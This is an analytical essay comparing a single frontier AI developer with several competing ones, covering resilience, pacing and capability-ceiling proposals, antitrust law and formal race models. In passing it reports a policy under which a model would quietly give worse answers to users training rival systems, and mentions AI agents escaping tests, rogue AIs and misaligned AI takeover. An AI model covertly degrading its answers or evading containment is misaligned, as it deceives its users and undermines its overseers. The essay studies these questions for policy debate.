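In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor criticize nonproliferation, which means limiting the number of organizations that can obtain powerful AI. When many products rely on one model, an attacker who finds a weakness in it can exploit it in all of them, just as worms in the 2000s spread through the many computers that ran Microsoft Windows. A society that relies on nonproliferation may also be poorly prepared if someone leaks a model's weights, an alignment method fails or an adversary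 trains its own model. And when only a few companies can build the best models, only their researchers have the deep access that safety research requires.

They would rather spend effort on what they call resilience, the capacity of a society to withstand harm and recover from it. In their 2026 essay, they give the examples of using AI to find security holes in hospitals and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic DNA more carefully. These measures would help no matter who had built the model. They think a nonproliferation policy could collapse if one technical advance made training much cheaper, and that the damage would be greater if the country had relied on that policy alone.

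Much of this also applies to a market of four companies, but a monopoly is the extreme case. The argument also depends on what AI turns out to be. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to spread slowly and to leave people in control, as earlier technologies did. They acknowledge that if future AI is a superintelligence, limiting the number of developers looks appealing and may be necessary. They also list promoting competition among the policies that might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and recommend that governments pursue these policies cautiously and be ready to change course. Someone who thinks superintelligence is likely within a few years could accept everything they say about Windows and still want a single developer.

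Bengio takes superintelligence seriously and still wants several laboratories. In 2023 he proposed a network of independent nonprofit laboratories in several democracies, devoted solely to defending humanity against rogue AIs. Governments would provide most of the money, and an umbrella organization would set safety standards and perhaps pool some of the computing power. The laboratories would keep their work secret from the public but share it with each other. The network's rules would forbid them to use AI for military or economic dominance.

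Bengio expects this arrangement to avoid any single point of failure. If one laboratory created a rogue AI, it would face several good AIs that were at least as capable. If one of the democracies collapsed, the others would have comparable AI to counterbalance it. The laboratories would still compete a little, as university researchers do, but without investors expecting rising revenue.

The proposal separates the advantages of having several developers from the disadvantages of a commercial race. However, the laboratories would have to share enough to keep any one from getting far ahead, and the more methods they shared, the more likely they would be to make the same mistake. Each additional laboratory would also give spies another place to steal from. The good AIs would have to stop a rogue AI before it did irreparable harm, and Bengio offers no proof that they could. He calls such defenses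 a "Plan B" for when regulation fails.

### Can rules tame one project?

Supporters of a single developer can answer that a well-designed project would not have all this power. Hadshar and Davidson themselves suggest several limits. The project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models close to its best with many private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. The law could stop the project from lobbying politicians, paying for advertisements or investing in media companies. It could also require the project to publish what its systems can do and what risks they pose. An international project could divide votes among its members, as Forethought's later plan does.

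A writer in the LessWrong discussion *How powerful AIs get cheap* prefers this approach to having several superintelligence projects, and takes nuclear weapons as the model. Enough people in the nuclear chain of command could in theory hold the rest of their country hostage, but the chain is so wide and complicated that they would find it difficult to agree to do so. The writer also points out that if anyone other than the state had final control over a superintelligent system, the state would no longer be in charge. This is a problem for supporters of competition, because dividing superintelligence among four companies could produce four private groups each able to defy the government.

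Hadshar and Davidson reply that rules of this kind are "a matter of policy, not competitive survival," and therefore easier to reverse. A company that cheats its customers may lose them to a rival whatever the law says, but a monopolist keeps its promises only while someone forces it to. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a project from ignoring the checks on it once it had enormous power, and they have not seen a plan that comes close to answering this. The nuclear example does not settle the matter, because a chain of command restrains its leaders only while the people in it can refuse orders, and Davidson and his colleagues worry about AI replacing those people.

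Competition depends on policy too, since a government can order a merger or stop enforcing antitrust law. Nor does competition make companies keep all their promises. OpenAI had plenty of rivals when it published principles that no longer mentioned stepping aside for a safer project. But separate companies are harder to abolish than a rule. A government might only have to persuade one agency to weaken a transparency rule, while closing four companies would mean overcoming four sets of owners, investors and employees with their own money and lawyers.

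An internal check could also last longer if the people who relied on it had some power of their own. For example, each member of an international project could keep some of the computers that ran the project's models. A government that lost an illegitimate vote could then switch off its share. This would still protect the government less than a separate developer would, because it would then have no comparable system to use.

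### What a state can demand from its supplier

In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic quarreled over how the military could use the company's models. Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that attack without human control, while the Pentagon wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose. The government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that threatens a company's business with the military and its contractors. Kapoor and Narayanan cite this as a worrying example of government control over AI. In March, Futurism interpreted the dispute as a sign that the government had begun taking what it wanted from the industry instead of asking for it.

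A government that has several suppliers can punish one with little harm to itself, since it can buy from the others. It can also look for a supplier that will agree to its terms. If each of four companies independently had a 70 percent chance of refusing some use of AI, the chance that all four would refuse would be 24 percent, compared with 70 percent for a single independent company. On these numbers, competition makes it easier for the government to get what it wants.

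But a sole supplier would probably not remain so independent. A government with no other supplier would have a much stronger reason to compel the company or take it over, and US law already provides some means, such as the Defense Production Act. If the government owned the only developer, only employees or officials could refuse its demands. Anthropic could refuse partly because it had other customers and because the armed forces could manage without it.

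The terms that companies accept also depend on what their rivals accept. Futurism quotes the journalist Casey Newton, who hoped that OpenAI might reach an agreement with some protections for Americans and that other companies would sign on to it. If enough of them did, the government could not find a supplier willing to work without those protections. The companies would then have the bargaining strength of a monopoly while remaining separate. But a company that agreed to drop the protections could win the contract, and the government would have strong reason to encourage one to do so.

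The dispute therefore only partly supports Hadshar and Davidson. Rivals did not prevent the government from pressing Anthropic hard, and they gave the government an alternative. But having several suppliers did preserve a company that could refuse in public and keep developing frontier models, which made the government's demand visible. Kevin Roose, Newton's podcast co-host, worried that people were watching "an early dress rehearsal" for nationalization. Under nationalization, a similar disagreement could take place entirely inside the government.

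### If power is concentrated anyway

A few companies may hold too much power even if they compete. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026), the computer scientist Andy Konwinski complains that a handful of private companies already decide who can work at the frontier and which lines of research they may follow. Konwinski gives the example of an Anthropic policy that could quietly worsen a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticized it. Konwinski objects less to the policy itself than to the company's assumption that it had the right to set it.

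He therefore wants a publicly supported research commons with enough computing power to work near the frontier, so that scientists could examine advanced AI without joining a private company. He thinks safety depends on correcting errors, and that more errors would be noticed if more people could take part. He concedes that the commons would not match the largest laboratories' budgets, so it would probably be more useful for studying their methods than for balancing their power.

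Hadshar and Davidson accept that centralization matters less if power would become concentrated anyway, but going from four developers to one could matter more than going from forty to four. Four companies can still expose one another, sell to one another's unhappy customers and give different answers to a government. But they might also collude, and one government could gain influence over all of them. If it became a major shareholder in every frontier developer, power would be less widely spread than the number of developers suggested. Thierer cites reports that US officials have discussed shares or profit-sharing with Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

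Another objection, from people who expect AI systems themselves to take control, is that if a misaligned AI disempowers everybody, it makes little difference whether one company or five held power beforehand. But this reduces the value of dividing power only in proportion to how likely such a takeover is. Someone who puts the chance at 10 percent under either arrangement should still give the danger of human dictatorship 90 percent of its full weight. If they put it at 80 percent, they should give that danger 20 percent of its weight and care much more about which arrangement makes an AI takeover less likely.

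The two dangers may also be connected. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* suggests that a person who tried to seize power with AI would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power themselves, because the plotter would have to trust the AI with the attempt and could not easily use other people to control it. If so, preventing coups would also prevent some AI takeovers, so even people who fear AI more than they fear dictators have some reason to want power divided.

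Hadshar and Davidson of Forethought oppose centralization partly because they fear dictatorship, but also because they think a merger would do little to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. They expect it to intensify the race with China. They also believe the government could regulate the worst effects of competition among Western developers, and that companies' wish to look responsible would counteract some of the rest. If the benefits of a merger are that small, even a moderate increase in the risk of dictatorship would make it a bad choice.

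Hadshar and Davidson list the ways in which each of these judgments could be wrong, and say that readers should not be very confident that centralizing would be good. The assumption about regulation looks especially doubtful. Hadshar and Davidson warn that good regulation is hard in such a new field, and in 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which people with very different views of AI support. But a government that cannot regulate several companies well may not run or supervise a single project well either. Hadshar and Davidson expect good versions of the two arrangements to be possible in roughly the same circumstances, because both depend heavily on the US government acting competently.

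## The case for rivals who slow down together

Some people who want to keep several developers propose that they all slow down together, by agreement or by law, to give them time for safety work. If everyone slows down equally, nobody loses their place. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival will still be three months ahead after both have waited two months. Each company also keeps competitors who know enough to find its faults, and its customers and employees can still go elsewhere.

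A developer that slows down alone mostly helps its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, although both would do better by cooperating. Suppose two developers would each get 2 points if both raced and 3 if both slowed down. If only one slowed down, it would get 0 and its rival would get 4. Racing is better for each developer in either case, so both race and get 2. With a 3-point penalty for racing, a developer would get 1 point for racing against a slow rival, compared with 3 for slowing down, and −1 for racing against another racer, compared with 0 for slowing down. Both would therefore slow down, and neither would incur the penalty.

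In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, report that more than 1,300 employees from every US frontier developer signed an open letter in 2026 asking the government to support work on the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. Fist and Khan favor preparing those tools now because little would be lost if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.

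### Amodei's plan

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), made the best-known proposal in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* argues that developers should keep training models but take enough time to make them safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He also thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak to show the faults that researchers now need to study. But the alignment researchers Scott Alexander talked to in 2023 thought they already had plenty to study.

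Amodei's plan has three steps. The first is for each frontier developer to give outside evaluators, from organizations such as METR, roughly the access that its own employees have. The second is for developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. The third is for democratic governments to try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. The steps need not happen in that order, and Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else. The evaluators matter to the rest of the plan because a developer is unlikely to keep a promise to slow down if it suspects that its rivals are secretly breaking theirs.

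By November Amodei was asking for a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for one, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes much of the detail:

- Developers would assess the risks of each new frontier model when they began training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would test the models.
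- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. Developers would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
- The law would pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei favors blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

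He would let the government block internal training and use as well as public releases. This goes further than the draft bill Anthropic had already shown to members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that under the draft, only the Commerce Department could act, by asking a federal judge to halt a model. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

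The waiting period is the most specific of these ideas. A developer that uses its newest model to write code and run experiments can build the next model sooner, which then speeds up the work again. The wait would delay each turn of this cycle, but staff could continue their research with the older model.

Eli Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have modeled the effect of the wait, assuming it begins in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small. They estimate that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges. If they are about right, the initial waiting period would provide less than half of even the shorter delay that Amodei hopes for, though the responsible agency could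 lengthen the wait.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and has also delayed a training run by six weeks. Lifland expects the 14-day wait would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks if Anthropic kept it up. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the offer almost too small to discuss. He supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models might bring AI to a dangerous level. Six 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks, and the real delay would be shorter because other work would continue during them.

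### A ceiling on capability

On November 22, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different kind of limit. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he asks developers to agree on a capability level that none will exceed until they can understand and monitor AI behavior much better. For example, they might first have to find a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes as it works.

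Pachocki would define the level partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI tests its models on its own code and reports the logarithm of their perplexity, where a lower score is better. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99. If the logarithms are natural, it gave the correct next piece a typical probability of 37 percent. GPT-4 scored 0.91, or 40 percent. At about 0.76, or 47 percent, a model began to solve open problems in mathematics that OpenAI's staff had thought about for years. Pachocki expects further large changes between 0.70 and 0.68, where the probability would be about 50 percent. He can't say what they will be, which is much of why he wants a limit there or earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* points out that he did not specify the first limit or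 a date for it.

He admits that the measure has weaknesses. Developers train and test on different data, and Microsoft's AI chief objects that their scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Perplexity also misses the gains that models make by learning to reason after their initial training. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later. A perplexity limit just below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025. Still, a METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes prefers a perplexity limit to a limit on computing power, because better algorithms keep getting more out of the same chips.

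A ceiling also lets followers catch up, whereas an equal waiting period keeps every company's relative position the same. If the leader stopped at the ceiling, a company four months behind could keep working until it got there too. The companies in front therefore have a commercial reason to prefer waiting periods, while those behind should prefer ceilings.

### One project for training

One compromise between a single developer and several is to divide the work. To limit a monopolist's power, Hadshar and Davidson suggest that one project do the large initial training and many companies adapt and sell the result. The same design appears in the LessWrong discussion of how powerful AIs get cheap. The project could take its time because it would have no rival in the most expensive stage. Customers could still choose among suppliers, who would compete on price and could look for faults in the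 model they received.

Pachocki's view that surprising new abilities come mainly from initial training offers some support for this. If he is right, a project that controlled that stage would control the most dangerous step. But the reasoning gains between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from later training, which the design would leave to competing companies. They could race one another for years to improve the same basic model. The project could forbid some kinds of adaptation in its licenses, though each prohibition would leave the companies with less to compete over.

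The companies would also be weaker critics than full rivals. They could test the model, but none of their engineers would have trained one like it, and they might not see the project's data or methods. A company that complained too loudly would risk getting the next model late, or not at all.

### Whether a joint slowdown is a cartel

Competitors normally may not agree to produce less or to improve their products more slowly. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some of these, including price fixing and plain limits on output, as illegal "per se," which means a good purpose is no defense. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason," weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a plain limit on output, and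 that a safety argument would then be unlikely to save it.

People who want developers to slow down together say that competition makes a product dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978 in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, one of the cases the firm cites. The society forbade its members to compete for work on price, and argued that such competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court held that Congress had already decided in favor of competition, and that a court could not excuse an agreement on the ground that competition itself was harmful.

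Sharing safety information is usually lawful because each company can still decide what to build and when to sell it. If OpenAI tells Google how its agents escaped from a test, Google can fix the same weakness and keep competing, but if both promise not to train a better model before spring, their customers have to wait for it. Holland & Knight similarly distinguishes companies that promise to slow down together from companies that jointly fund safety research but set their own timetables. A federal law on cooperative research gives such joint research projects partial protection.

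Participants in the public debate have often mixed up these two kinds of cooperation. Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." The Indian Express reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, saw no need for one and said OpenAI had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Antitrust experts told the newspaper that existing law allows companies to coordinate against catastrophic risks. Several cited an earlier statement by the antitrust authorities that permits companies to share cybersecurity information.

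Lehane was probably right about conversations, but conversations alone don't give any company room to slow down. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, the legal scholar Nicholas Felstead (2026) argues that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated and verified pause. By October the companies seem to have been asking for more than Amodei's narrow waiver. In *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, Koenig (2026) reports that they had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

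Clearer legal guidance might be enough to enable the milder forms of cooperation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the laboratories that working together could attract antitrust regulators, and notes that Anthropic had asked for guidance on what the law allows. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) argues that policymakers already have the tools to help. For example, the Justice Department can issue a business review letter stating whether it intends to challenge a plan. But in December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission and the department's antitrust division withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. A business review letter also would not stop customers or smaller rivals from suing.

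The current FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is more worried about the companies' motives. Speaking for himself and without naming Anthropic, he said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thinks the regulations would keep newcomers out while the exemption let the established companies cooperate. Koenig's headline attributes the phrase "moat-digging" to the Trump administration. In business slang, a moat is whatever protects a company from competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, also objected to a few companies with common commercial interests writing the rules behind a waiver.

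Their suspicion has a basis, because if developers agreed to train their next models later, each could put off spending billions of dollars without fear of losing customers. The agreement might therefore raise profits even if it did nothing for safety. Ferguson also regards the existing competition as healthy. In August he called it "pretty ferocious" and cited the almost weekly release of new models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). People who fear a race between developers would cite the same releases as evidence of one.

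The charge that the companies want to shut out newcomers is weaker, at least against Anthropic's published framework. According to Baker Botts, the framework's rules would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. A small company would be exempt until it became a serious competitor. A common ceiling would help newcomers catch up. Suspicion would be justified if an agreement instead assigned each company a share of the available computing power, because that would make it harder for them to catch up.

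Congress has also considered an antitrust exemption, in an effort associated with Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill earlier in the year. The word "sought" in the headline suggests that the exemption had not lasted, and the companies were still asking for one in October. In November, members of Congress were pressing for stricter chip export controls in the year-end defense bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

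Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by setting the limits itself, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring with each other. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei says that laws take time and AI is advancing quickly, so he wants voluntary standards as well. But voluntary standards carry most of the legal risk.

### Making it hold

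Someone has to check whether each developer is slowing down. Outsiders can easily see a public release, but a waiting period restricts what a company does internally, which is harder to see. Anthropic's version forbids its staff to use a new model for research on improving future models' capabilities but allows them to use it for other work. An engineer might ask the model to repair a program that both the safety team and the training team rely on. An evaluator would need to know the company's work very well to say whether that broke the rule. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomes Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments to embedded evaluators. He adds that neither company has given them the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets.

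The agreement must also cover companies that do not want to join. If four developers stopped at a ceiling and a fifth was two months behind, it could pass them in two months. The four would then have to give up either the lead or the agreement. Mowshowitz doubts that rules on risk reports would bind an unwilling company, since xAI, Meta or Anthropic itself could write a report that satisfied the law without taking it seriously. Schiff thinks voluntary promises are not enough. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* quotes him blaming the profit motive and a "collective action problem" across the industry.

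President Trump prefers voluntary commitments and could veto a binding US law. Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each, or 290 and 67 if everyone votes, so Democrats would need either Trump's consent or many Republican votes.

Foreign developers limit a joint American slowdown just as they limit a national monopolist. Most estimates put Chinese developers six to nine months behind, so the one- to two-year American pause that Amodei has in mind would outlast that lead. He would try to lengthen the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, protecting models from theft, and stopping foreign developers from training on American models' answers. ChinaTalk's estimates suggest that the last of these could extend the lead to a little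 over a year, enough for only the shortest pause in Amodei's range.

Lifland thinks the problem is much larger, because he expects that developers will need many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe. He would pause American AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could manage without losing. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The American and Chinese governments have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but it does not limit what either country may train.

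## Would a monopolist spend its slack on safety?

A single developer would have slack but might not use it for safety. It could train larger models, pay its owners more, or stop trying so hard. Anyone arguing for a single developer therefore has to explain why a company that no longer fears its rivals would be careful. The best-known formal model of an AI race seems to offer a reason.

### The race on paper

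*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

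A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers losing as bad as a disaster if e is 1. When µ is large, skill matters more than risk-taking, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Every team picks the level of safety that is best for it given what the others do, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The result depends on what the teams know:

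- If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses s = µ/(en). The chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero once µ reaches en.
- If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) while µ is below en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)^n/((n + 1)µ^n) above that.
- If every team knows every capability, the best team wins and chooses s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second-best team. The chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) while µ is below e. Above that, it is larger than this formula gives by (µ − e)^(n+1)/(e(n + 1)µ^n).

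The first result comes from considering a team that cuts safety by a small amount ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut only makes its AI more dangerous, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en).

Suppose that µ is 2 and enmity is at its maximum of 1. The formulas give these chances of disaster, with a last column for five teams that have half as much enmity:

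| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Every capability | 42% | 67% | 45% |

Going from two teams to five makes the race much more dangerous. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the danger rises because the best team's average lead falls from two-thirds of a point to one-third, leaving it less room for precautions. But in that case, halving the enmity among five teams reduces the danger almost as much as removing three of them. Armstrong and colleagues recommend both mergers and efforts to build trust.

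Extra teams can also reduce the danger slightly. If capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. With µ at 4 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five.

In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, so the weaker of two states sometimes wins. In their formula, a lead of half a point might give a 62 percent chance of victory in one race and 99 percent in another, depending on how decisive small leads are. They find that races are usually more dangerous when small leads are more decisive. They also find that rivals who know each other's capabilities run less risk than rivals who know only their own, except when small leads are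 highly decisive. Learning the gap between them makes rivals compete less if it is large, but cut safety drastically if it is small.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies how companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more companies share the same total resources, they spend a larger share on speed, and the risk of doom rises. Above a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article by her school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hurt each company whether or not it took part, so each may as well try to win. A lone developer in the same position could choose not to build AGI.

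According to UChicago Harris, giving companies more resources can also make them safer when there are few of them, because they can spend more on safety while they improve their systems. This is close to the argument from slack, although it does not single out one developer as the ideal number. The three economists find that consolidation helps in some circumstances, and that a cautious public project could also help by giving private competitors a reason to slow down.

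### A team with nobody to beat

A lone team in *Racing to the Precipice* would win at any level of safety. Its expected payoff would equal s, so it would choose complete safety, and the chance of disaster would be zero. The formulas above do not apply to it because they all assume that another team might win.

This apparently strong support for a single developer follows from the model's assumption that safety only slows a team down, and that speed is useful only for beating rivals. A team with no rivals therefore loses nothing by being careful. The model shows how rivals could make a team careless, but it cannot show that a real monopolist would be careful.

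Real precautions take time and money, and an impatient monopolist might not want to spend them. Suppose six months of testing would cost it about 5 percent of the present value of its profits, as in the earlier example, and would reduce the chance of a disaster that ruined the company from 2 percent to 1 percent. It could expect 98 percent of the possible profits if it launched immediately and about 94 percent if it waited, so a monopolist that cared only about profit would launch. Waiting would be better for society if the disaster would also do damage worth more than about three and a half times those profits.

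Revenue targets would add to the pressure. A company that has borrowed heavily to build data centers has to pay its lenders on fixed dates, and a manager whose bonus depends on this year's sales has little reason to wait until next year. Prestige could matter even to people who don't need the money. A founder who wants to be remembered as the inventor of AGI may be unwilling to leave the last step to a successor.

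The teams in the model also know exactly how safe their AI is. A real developer has to estimate this, and if it mistook a 10 percent risk for a 1 percent risk, it might see no reason to use its slack for safety work.

Lastly, the model assigns payoffs only to the teams, so it ignores harm to anyone outside the race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that it gives every company a payoff of 0 in a disaster, which implies that a disaster would hurt them all equally. A monopolist might behave very differently if an accident would cost it a week's revenue but kill other people.

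*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops the assumption that a company without competition gives up nothing by being safe. In its model, two companies improve their technology until they decide to stop for good. Better technology brings higher profits, but while either company is advancing the frontier, a disaster could permanently end the profits of both. Once both have stopped, they keep earning without further risk. Each company therefore weighs the growth in its profits against the chance of losing them.

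In the paper's comparison, a monopolist is a company whose competitor is stuck at its starting technology. Rivals never stop advancing their technology before the monopolist would. The monopolist still continues past the point where danger begins, until the risk added by a little more progress is at least as large as the percentage increase in its profits.

In one of their examples, better technology makes production cheaper and the risk per unit of progress is constant. The monopolist stops after 0.511 units of progress, while two rivals may continue to 0.588. At the example's rate of risk, this gives a 22.5 percent chance of disaster with the monopolist and 25.5 percent with the rivals. In another example, the more advanced company takes a larger share of the market and the risk grows as the technology improves. With one set of values, the chance of disaster is about 44 percent with the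 monopolist and 78 percent with the rivals.

These values are illustrations, not estimates for AI. They suggest that a monopoly could prevent anywhere from very little risk to a great deal, depending on how profitable it is to be ahead. In both examples, the monopolist knowingly takes a chance of ruin that most people outside the company would find appalling. Fudenberg and Koh count disaster only as lost profit, so adding harm to the public would make the monopolist's choice look worse.

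A monopolist has another advantage in their model, because it doesn't need to know what anyone else is doing. If two competitors each learn only after a long delay that the other has stopped, both may keep racing until disaster is certain. Competitors could reduce this problem by letting outsiders monitor them, as in Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators.

### The quiet life

Even a monopolist that did not care about safety might develop AI more slowly. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave a reason that economists later named the replacement effect. Suppose a monopolist earns $10 billion a year from its current AI and would earn $12 billion from a better one. The better AI would add $2 billion a year to its income. A newcomer might earn only $8 billion a year from the same AI, but all of it would be new income, so the newcomer has more reason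 to invest.

The replacement effect may be weaker for AI than this example suggests. Arrow's result concerns inventions that make an existing product cheaper to produce. According to *Product Innovation Incentives*, the result can reverse for new products. In one version of its analysis, a monopolist that sells the old product gains more from a new one than a competitor would, as long as the new one is better. The monopolist can set both prices so that the old product doesn't undercut the new one. AI developers usually sell each new model as better than the last, so a monopolist might still have good reason to hurry.

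The replacement effect could also discourage safety work. If a monopolist spent a year making its current AI more reliable, most buyers of the improved version would be people who had already paid for the old one. They might pay a little more, but even without the improvement they would have had no competitor to switch to.

John Hicks suggested a simpler reason why monopolists might not try hard. In a 1935 survey of the theory of monopoly, he wrote that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life." Managers with no serious competition may prefer to avoid difficult decisions, even ones that would increase profits.

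Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2003) tested a related idea in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*. In the 1980s many American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder, which protected managers from being replaced by buyers who thought they could run the company better. Because the laws applied to companies incorporated in a state, wherever their factories were, Bertrand and Mullainathan could compare factories in the same place whose owners had different degrees of protection. After the laws passed, protected companies paid higher wages, closed fewer old factories and opened fewer new ones, and their productivity and profits fell.

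The laws protected managers from takeovers rather than from competitors, so this is indirect evidence about monopoly. *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* (Xavier Giroud and Holger Mueller, 2010) provides more direct evidence, finding that the same laws reduced profitability in industries with little competition but had no significant effect in competitive ones. Competition seems to have kept managers working hard even when they no longer feared a takeover.

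These results support part of the case for a single developer, since managers who open fewer factories might also train fewer dangerous models. They undermine another part, since managers who avoid closing an old factory might also avoid a quarrel with the team that built an unsafe system. Safety work involves tedious checking and unwelcome news, and a manager who wants a quiet life will be tempted to avoid both.

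### Whether customers would pay for it

A monopolist might invest in safety because customers want it. But *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (Spence, 1975) showed that a monopolist can choose the wrong level of quality. The price it can charge depends on the least eager buyers, who would leave if the price rose any further, while the benefit to customers as a whole depends on the average buyer.

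Suppose a safety feature costs $5 per customer. The average customer would pay $8 for it, but the least eager customers would pay only $3. If the monopolist added the feature and raised its price by $3, it would keep all its customers but lose $2 on each. It would therefore leave the feature out, even though the feature is worth more to customers as a group than it costs.

The monopolist may instead provide more safety than the average customer wants if the least eager customers hesitate because they distrust AI, since those customers may value safety more than the others do. Spence's argument therefore doesn't imply that a monopolist's product will be less safe. But it leaves out the wishes of people who never buy the product, who would include many victims of an AI disaster.

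Competition has different effects at different points in the supply chain. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. For example, travel agencies might use it to answer customers' questions. If a chatbot gave a customer bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency's reputation would suffer. Each agency can reduce such accidents by paying for extra training on its own data, and the developer can reduce them by training the model that all the agencies use.

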